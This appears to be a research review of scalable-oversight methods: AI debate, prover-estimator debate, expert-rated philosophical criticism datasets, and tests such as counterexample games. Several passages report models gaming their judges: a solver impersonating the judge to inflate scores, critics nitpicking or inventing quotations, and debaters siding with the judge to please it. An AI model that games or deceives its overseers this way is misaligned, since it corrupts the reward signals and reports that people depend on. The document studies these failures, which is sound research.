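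The verified quotations gave judges some facts they could be sure of. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of only one or two turns, on questions from the same collection, had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that part of the advantage came from giving them evidence. A philosophical thought experiment usually has no hidden passage to quote from.

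### Judges who can see the whole problem

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only the solver's defense. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

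In the other two pairs, the critic recognized wrong solutions about as well as the judge did, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish that debate failed for these reasons. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

These models had no special training in debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

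Adding a critic that gained whatever the solver lost kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the right answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near that peak.

But in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Even with a limit, a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to nitpick, because only the verdict affected its reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations.

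Results with human judges are less encouraging than those of 2024. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Judging by the percentages, the main debate condition had about 92 people, so their final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, and the debates probably helped mainly by weakening such beliefs.

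Among model judges that started without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Judges assigned opposing beliefs also discussed the debates in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Adding copies of a judge can therefore make verdicts worse if the copies then try to agree.

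Rhetoric can also sway a verdict when the other side can reply. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case designed to stick. The researchers varied whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side using these techniques, and only 30% of participants could identify that side.

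The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only versions that had already swayed at least one of six model judges. They found that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each, so the gap may exist because two of the stories were easier.

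### Pleasing readers and winning concessions

If verdicts reward rhetoric, one alternative is to score a debate's logic separately. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, with 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models: GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model debated alone, as a team of agents that proposed and selected sentences, and as a team that could also look up relevant arguments.

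For the readers' score, the researchers showed people pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked which speaker was more persuasive. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs. For the logic score, software classified each sentence as a move in a formal dialogue, such as making a claim, asking why or giving a reason, and recorded what each debater was committed to. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. The researchers counted a debate as a draw if neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a student took part.

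They turned both sets of results into rankings with the same kind of formula that reward models use. All nine model configurations took the top nine places with readers, but four of them fell out of the top ten on logic:

| Configuration | Rank with readers | Rank on logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with lookup | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with lookup | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
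| GPT-4o, team | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, team with lookup | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, team | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, alone | 9 | 12 |

The student who came first on logic had ranked only 15th with readers. The two rankings put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite order, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' polished arguments were not reliably strong on logic. The models still did better than the students on average. Their average rank fell from 5 with readers to 8 on logic, while the students' improved from 16 to about 14. Five students made the top ten on logic (the paper's text says six, but its table lists five).

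The logic score is also a doubtful measure of logic. Each model judged whether it had conceded, so a model could avoid losing by never admitting defeat, while one that gave way to a good objection would lose. Some of the models that fell furthest may have been those that conceded most readily. Nobody checked whether the premises were true or whether the conclusions followed from them.

The comparisons between students and models are weak too. Only 48 of the debates involved a student, and Mistral Medium, which did well on logic, never faced one. The researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Readers saw four turns at a time, but the logic score depended on the whole debate, so the rankings could differ even if both scores measured the same quality. The experiment shows that pleasing readers and winning concessions are different skills, but neither score is a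 good measure of soundness.

### Arguing for what a model already believes

A debater might argue better for claims it believes, which would favor true claims only where its beliefs are true. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

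All four models won more often when they argued for what they already believed. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it preferred those written against a model's own beliefs. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence. The researchers suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments. This explanation comes from research on human liars, and the researchers doubt that it applies to AI.

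Debaters may have been more persuasive when arguing for their own beliefs because the judge already favored the same side. When debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, Claude, the judge, chose the same side of a question in an average of 84.5% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If a debater agreed with the judge on 80% of questions, and the judge's favored side won 84.5% of the time, the debater would win about 71% of the debates in which it argued for its own beliefs (0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.155) and 29% of the others, even if its arguments were equally good in both.

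A debate between models with similar training could mainly reward the opinions they share. Jones and colleagues' experiments left open a similar possibility, that models argue best for the answers they would give by default. The debaters also tried to please the judge. When told that the judge disagreed with them, they often chose to defend the judge's side.

Arguments that agreed with the writer's beliefs won more verdicts but got lower quality ratings than arguments that didn't. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether the verdicts or the ratings are the better guide to soundness.

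### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an honest, capable debater with a fair judge can lose to an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions.

The simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater chooses some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors that nobody can work out. The method for counting primes fails here because Bob no longer knows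 which half to challenge.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried by the physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, the debater picks a relevant claim that would help the case and has about an even chance of being true even if the conclusion is false. After repeating this many times, the debater has enough false but plausible claims to support almost anything, and doesn't know which are false.

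If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, the argument looks like a correct one. Rejecting every long argument would also rule out many correct ones. Even if an argument is correct, a judge who is 99% sure of each step, with independent doubts about different steps, should be only 37% sure that all 100 are right (0.99¹⁰⁰).

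### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed reply, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. Alice earns a reward if Bob's estimates are inconsistent and she has correctly said whether his estimate for the larger claim was too high or too low. She then chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

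Suppose Alice makes ten claims in a debate with Bob, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides another flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Because Alice can't find the flaws, she can't earn much reward from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low without needing vastly more computing power than she does.

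Bob could also assign low probabilities to true claims. An honest Alice can beat him only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors about the parts cause only limited errors about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. (The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a revision from July 2026 fixes the mistake.)

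For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning that majority requires a quarter of the favorable studies to be wrong, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps is wrong has a ρ of 10. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is

minimum reward = 1 / ρ^(d + 1)

where *d* is the number of times the debaters break a claim into parts. With three levels, the minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. To distinguish honesty from luck, Bob has to keep a dishonest Alice's reward below that minimum. The proven limit on his work grows with the square of the precision he needs, so it would be about 1,500 times higher for the ten-step argument, other things equal.

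The protocol therefore protects the judge from obfuscated falsehoods but also rejects some true arguments. This is sensible when accepting a falsehood would be dangerous, though the judge doesn't learn which of the rejected arguments were true.

### Why philosophy is the harder case

Many philosophical arguments need all their premises, so they become less stable as they get longer. An argument with three premises has a ρ of only 3, which is better than in the drug example. But opponents usually demand an argument for each premise, then for the premises of those arguments, and the minimum reward shrinks at every level.

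A deeper problem is that the guarantees assume the honest prover knows the answer to every smaller question and the final human judgment is correct. In the argument about fishing, a debate could quickly narrow the disagreement to whether pain matters equally regardless of who feels it, but a human judge would then have to answer that question. Irrelevant details can change people's answers to such questions, as the order of the trolley cases did for professional philosophers. If judges share a bias, a debater can win by predicting it and appealing to it.

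Developers would also have trouble noticing that a debate had gone wrong. Kenton and colleagues could see that their solver was fooling the judge because they had an answer key. Without one, they would have seen only rising scores. They warn that a model judge may have much more trouble telling persuasive or flattering arguments from sound reasoning on subjective questions than on mathematical ones. Without an answer key, developers also couldn't directly test whether the critic was better than the judge at recognizing bad arguments, which seemed to matter in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

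Debate is more promising for flaws that are easy to recognize once pointed out. For example, a critic could point out the gap in Mannino's argument, and a reader could confirm it without first settling the dispute about causing harm and failing to prevent it. This requires one good criticism and a way to tell good criticisms from bad ones, rather than a long debate.

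## Expert ratings of philosophical criticism

Few philosophical debates end, but people on both sides often agree about which objections matter. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) build on this observation in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, arguing that a criticism is easier to judge than a philosophical conclusion, especially when the judge can see the exact text being criticized.

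Suppose, for example, that Alice argues for utilitarianism, though nobody knows whether it is the right moral theory. Bob could reply that people's reactions to the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. But the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases, and the trolley objection is much weaker if she has already dealt with the theory's counterintuitive results. Someone can agree with these assessments without taking a side on utilitarianism.

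Cooper and colleagues also assume that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. They offer less support for this assumption. People usually form philosophical views by weighing arguments, but it doesn't follow that those who weigh them better end up with truer views.

### The aunt whose beliefs are all true

One text in the dataset attacks the view that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises, often put as "you can't get an ought from an is". It runs:

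1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look factual. The first describes what someone believes and the second describes how accurate her beliefs are.

A weak criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what someone believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. A much better criticism is that, for the argument to work, the second premise has to include a moral claim, namely that whenever Dahlia thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it.

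Three experts rated both criticisms on seven scales from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the weak one:

| Scale | What it measures | Weak criticism, experts | Weak criticism, Opus 4 | Strong criticism, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the criticism refutes those claims | 0–0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
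| Correctness | How much of what the criticism says is true | 0–0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 | 0.9–1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one problem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1 |

Opus 4 came close to identifying the mistake. It described the first premise as "grammatically descriptive" but still concluded that the premise contained a hidden moral claim. It called this a well-known fallacy, so it may have matched the argument to a familiar objection without checking whether the objection applied.

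The example fits the thesis well in one respect, because the weak criticism fails whether or not an "ought" can follow from an "is". The verdict on the strong criticism is easier to dispute. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise is a claim about someone's accuracy, like "everything in this almanac is true", and that the dispute is over whether such a claim counts as moral.

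### How the scales work

Several rules for raters stop persuasive wording from earning points. An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 against an argument for dualism. How confidently the critic writes doesn't affect strength either. Generic complaints, such as that the text doesn't justify its claims, normally score 0 as well. If a critic adds a false statement to a good argument, correctness falls, but strength usually stays the same because the good argument still stands.

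Raters multiply centrality by strength to estimate how far a criticism refutes the whole position. Suppose a text argues that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack only makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. The product is 1/6, which matches the proportional fall in the chance of Z from 75% to 62.5%.

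The product was more reliable than the individual ratings multiplied to get it. For example, a complaint that a voting system fails some unimportant test could count as a successful attack on a minor claim or as a failed attack on a major one. Raters who interpreted such a complaint differently could still agree on the product, so Cooper and colleagues compare only that.

Rating a criticism's strength still requires judgment. The rules define strength as how much the criticism would lower the confidence of someone who had found the claims convincing, so each rating is an expert's estimate of how persuasive the criticism deserves to be.

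### How far the experts agreed

The dataset contains 951 criticisms of 442 positions, taken from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Models wrote about half the criticisms. The topics include ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, but one of them, Emery Cooper, rated all except five of the criticisms. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, a rating typically took 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and sometimes more than 30.

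To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers take the gap between them on each scale and compute

disagreement = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

If the human rater found a criticism too unclear to follow, the disagreement measure uses only the gaps in clarity and overall score. Opus 4's ratings of the weak criticism differed from Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, for a disagreement of 0.73. Opus 4's average disagreement across the dataset was 0.24.

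Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of the criticisms that Cooper rated, and his average disagreement with her first ratings was 0.139. On those same criticisms, the average for GPT-5, the best model the researchers tested in 2025, was 0.208. The other two frequent raters also disagreed with Cooper less than GPT-5 did.

A further test measured the effect of discussion on ratings. Four raters independently scored 52 criticisms, and two more scored some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Their average disagreement with the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the group's average includes their own final scores.

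Many early disagreements had mundane causes, such as different readings of an ambiguous text or a careless guess about how much of a criticism was true. Raters with opposite views on a conclusion could still agree on how strong a criticism of it was, which is probably the best evidence for the thesis.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a criticism of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free because only active interference by others can do that. The critic asked readers to compare someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. It seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four experts gave this criticism overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and the scores differed because the experts disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. When a criticism relies on an intuition about a case, raters have to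 judge the case themselves, and even professional philosophers' judgments about cases are affected by the order in which the cases are presented.

Another dispute concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken that objection into account.

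Background knowledge causes similar trouble. One text in the dataset argues that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic could reply that the selected child isn't worse off, because that child would not otherwise have existed. The reply relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Many people find that view attractive at first, but there are well-known arguments against it. A rater has to decide whether to count those arguments even though neither text mentions them.

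Experts can also agree and be wrong. The best direct evidence that judgments of argument quality track the truth comes from problems with known answers. Karvetski, Stone and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of written arguments and asked which was better reasoned. Experts chose the argument for the more accurate solution 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.2% for novices. Expert judgment was therefore informative but wrong about a quarter of the time. The same check can't be run on utilitarianism, because there is no known answer to compare the judgments with.

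### How well models match the experts

For ranking models, Cooper and colleagues prefer a simpler measure based on pairs of criticisms of the same position. A model that puts a pair in the same order as Cooper gets an error of 0. If it reverses the order, its error is the difference between her two overall scores, so a reversal adds little error when she scored the two criticisms almost equally. If it gives a tie, its error is half that difference. The researchers average the errors within each position and then across positions.

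The measure can miss serious mistakes. Cooper gave the weak criticism of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Opus 4's error on that pair would still be 0 as long as it gave the strong criticism more than 0.9.

Across 856 pairs, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.083 for OpenAI's o3-pro, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.146 for the older GPT-4o. Random ratings had an error of 0.173. Because random ratings reverse about half the pairs, reversing every pair would give an error of about 0.346. GPT-5 therefore put roughly 77% of the pairs in the right order, weighting pairs by the size of their difference. The 95% margins of error were around 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but they all clearly did better than GPT-4o.

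Newer and larger models were generally better judges, much as they are better at other tests. Cooper and colleagues had worried that the opposite might happen, because companies train models to please users or to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas.

The 2026 models do better still. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) expanded the dataset, now called LMCA, to 1,461 criticisms and 2,140 ratings. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and tests of consistency and of decision theory make up the rest. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6 out of 100. Scores have risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024.

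The LMCA part of the index has replaced the pairwise error with a score that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach that limit around August 2027. After that, researchers couldn't use the dataset to distinguish a model that judges better than the experts from one that merely shares fewer of their quirks.

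### Whether reasoning helps

Many recent models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check the result. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they used extended reasoning. Extended reasoning lowered the pairwise error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Claude Opus 4 improved from 0.099 to 0.094, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. The average improvement was about 0.001, far smaller than the margins of error. The researchers' best guess is that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to conceptual ones.

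This is weaker evidence against the value of reasoning in general than it sounds, because the prompt told every model to think step by step. Models without extended reasoning still wrote out some reasoning before giving a score, so the comparison is between ordinary written reasoning and the kind that developers specially train.

A later project, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, tested whether models rate criticisms better when they reason step by step first than when they answer immediately. Reasoning reduced the pairwise error of Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, from 0.108 to 0.100. It reduced the error of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 by almost a quarter, from 0.065 to 0.050. This was a small test without margins of error, but it suggests that stronger models benefit more from reasoning before they rate a criticism.

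How a model reasons may also matter more than how long it reasons. Cooper and colleagues describe Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia as fairly typical, in that the model reached a verdict without much thought. Showing models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

### Style as a clue to quality

A model could match the experts without understanding the criticisms. The weak criticisms in the dataset are disproportionately model-written, while the researchers' own long criticisms are almost always strong, so a model that recognized the researchers' prose would do quite well. The experts didn't see who had written a criticism, but they could often tell when a model had, so the same clue may have influenced their ratings.

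The training project's researchers tested this possibility by training Qwen to predict the experts' ratings immediately, without writing any reasoning, and then testing it on criticisms it hadn't seen. The error fell in all five splits of the data into training and test sets, closing about half of the gap between the untrained model and Opus. In one split, longer training cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

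Most of the gain came from rejecting bad criticisms. In one test set, the expert considered some criticisms nearly worthless. The untrained model gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. The trained model gave such scores to none of them.

The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for quality. Another possible explanation is how Cooper and colleagues assembled the dataset. They had models write many criticisms, asked their best model judges to rate them, and kept some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly. This process selected for criticisms that impressed model judges, and some of the highly rated ones were bad.

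The trained model kept its advantage on paraphrased criticisms, so it had learned more than to distrust particular wording. It could still be relying on superficial features that survive a paraphrase, such as how many separate points a criticism makes. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with the trained model doing worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. Longer training might help, since it lowered the error on Mandarin in the one division where the researchers tried it, but the trained model had already been ahead there.

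The project's larger aim is to use such a judge as a reward model to train models to write better philosophical arguments. Its researchers expect reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits weaknesses in the judge instead of arguing better. The dataset's reliance on one main rater would matter more during such training, because a judge that learned Emery Cooper's ratings would share her tendency to overvalue certain things, and training would push models toward them.

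### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) applied a similar idea to plans for AI safety research, whose value is also hard to verify. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, each answering a motivating question. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal separately, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

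The two pairs never spoke to each other, so one can serve as a check on the other. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with those in the other pair about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterward, they agreed 49% of the time. Among people who said they were strongly confident, agreement with the other pair rose from 59% to 68%, but that rise could be due to chance. These results are a reason to be cautious about the much closer agreement that Cooper and colleagues found after their meetings, since everyone whose scores they compared had taken part in the same discussion.

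For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only cases in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above another. That left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would rank a pair the same way 77% of the time. The usual measure of agreement, which requires another person to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

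Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. The test had 92 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so nearly all the models were within the range that guessing could produce.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to models focusing on how well a proposal answered its motivating question, which the instructions told them not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would have got about half of those right, so on these pairs the model may have preferred what the experts disliked. When the researchers hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their stated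 probabilities by up to 25 points when the order of the proposals was reversed.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It improved by the same amount when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model gained from extra reasoning in both versions of the test. Together with the results on philosophical criticisms, this suggests that extra reasoning can improve judgment on conceptual questions but that most models don't yet use it well.

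A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had put enough effort into forming a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. This may help explain why Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE even though it had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which consists mostly of ratings of philosophical criticisms. Those ratings came from a detailed rubric and, for many of the difficult cases, long discussions, so they probably give a model more to learn or predict than quick overall impressions do.

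The labels in TASTE record which proposals researchers preferred, not which would have led to better research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research judgment by results. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model chose what experiments to run and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental computation to reach the same score. Models may judge better when results can correct them along the way. Experts' first impressions of a proposal may also be a poor guide to how the work would turn out, in which case a model could disagree with the labels in TASTE and be right.

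## Counterexamples, consistency and proof as tests of philosophical claims

Ratings, votes and debate verdicts record how people react to an argument. Philosophers also examine the claim itself by looking for counterexamples, checking whether it contradicts something else its defenders believe, or trying to derive it from premises that are hard to reject. Each test still depends on someone's judgment at some point, and an error there can let an unsound claim pass.

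### One model attacks, another repairs

A counterexample is a case in which a general claim is false. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about a person who lends you a weapon while sane and demands it back after going mad. One convincing counterexample refutes a definition, and the usual response is to revise the definition and look for another counterexample.

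In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test and revise definitions of 20 concepts, such as friendship, lying and forgiving. Each chain of revisions started from a simple definition by Drucker, a philosopher. A model described a realistic scenario that the definition would misclassify, a fresh copy or another model revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. In some chains, Claude Opus 4.5 did both tasks for 10 rounds. In others, models from three companies took turns at random for 50 rounds.

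The chain for "game" began with the definition "an activity done for fun". The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Poker is still a game, so the definition was too narrow. All five human raters (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted this case, and so did Opus, which also served as the judge.

After the repair, the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five raters rejected it because they didn't think such play was a game. Opus accepted it, saying that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call it one. Ordinary usage is fair evidence about what a word means, but the appeal to experts would get no credit under Cooper and colleagues' rules for rating criticism. A bad counterexample can do more than waste a round, since a repair that made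 room for make-believe would make the definition worse in the judgment of four raters.

The raters judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a rater and Opus, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. These figures imply that raters agreed on average with only 47% of Opus's acceptances but 90% of its rejections, so its rejections were much more reliable.

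People disagreed with one another too. Depending on the pair, two raters gave the same verdict on 57–78% of the cases, and a rater and Opus agreed on 57–72%. In one case, accusing was defined as "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters thought it refuted the definition, one thought the mother was making an accusation, and the fifth found the definition ambiguous.

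### Longer definitions that were no more accurate

Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of accuracy rose during the first two rounds and then leveled off, while its ratings of conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. If this drop meant that the definitions had become harder to refute, their accuracy ratings should have kept rising.

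A likelier explanation is that the models kept revising definitions in response to counterexamples that didn't refute them. Even by Opus's lenient count, about four in five counterexamples in these chains were invalid. Models often responded by adding another exception to the definition, and letting them see the earlier rounds didn't help. These accuracy ratings depend on Opus's judgment. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't have people play the same game, so the experiment doesn't show that philosophers would have done better in 50 quick rounds.

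A bad definition can pass this test because nobody thinks of the case that refutes it, or because it is vague. One definition of a neighbor required "close proximity", and a model generated the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbor might live two miles away. Opus and the human raters rejected it because two miles can count as close in the country. They were probably right, but a word that can be reinterpreted to fit each new case protects false definitions as well as true ones. The principle "never lie without a good enough reason" is safe from counterexamples in the same way, because a defender can say of any acceptable lie that the reason was good enough.

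Counterexamples can also lead people to reject a true principle. A moral counterexample works only if people judge the case as its author expects, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which cases are presented changes even philosophers' judgments. A skilled persuader could exploit this by choosing when to present a case.

### Consistent and wrong

If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is false. A person can learn this without knowing the right answer, which makes contradictions especially useful on conceptual questions. Consistency is much weaker evidence of truth. An atlas with east and west swapped throughout would put Paris east of Prague and Prague west of Paris, and all its statements about direction would agree with one another. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, all of them consistent.

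In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that a model can become more consistent without judging better. They hoped to improve the moral judgment of a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding good arguments. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic literary works and used a logic solver to confirm that, in each, a character could fulfill either of two duties but not both. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training reinforced the winners.

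The researchers tested the model on other moral questions before and after this training:

| What the model did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

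Siding with whoever tells the story is also inconsistent, because the model agrees with each party to a dispute when that party describes it. Training roughly halved one kind of inconsistency but left this one almost unchanged. The model also became less consistent at judging arguments. When it compared pairs from a separate collection, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of cases, up from about 30% before training.

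The fable test measures whether a model finds the intended lesson, not whether the lesson is true, so we can infer little about ethics from the small drop in accuracy. But these results also give no evidence that the steadier verdicts were better. The style of the model's arguments did change, with "must" and "should" appearing more often and "because" and "though" less often.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, was enough to reduce changes of verdict to 2.1%. It also raised the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing to 29%.

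### Values that conflict

Consistency is a useful check in geography because facts about places fit together, but Queloz (2025) argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that moral truths may not. His argument relies on value pluralism, the view that there are many basic values, such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality. Pluralists hold that some of these values conflict by their nature, not just because time or money is short, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. If they are right, we have no reason to expect the truths about values to form a single consistent system.

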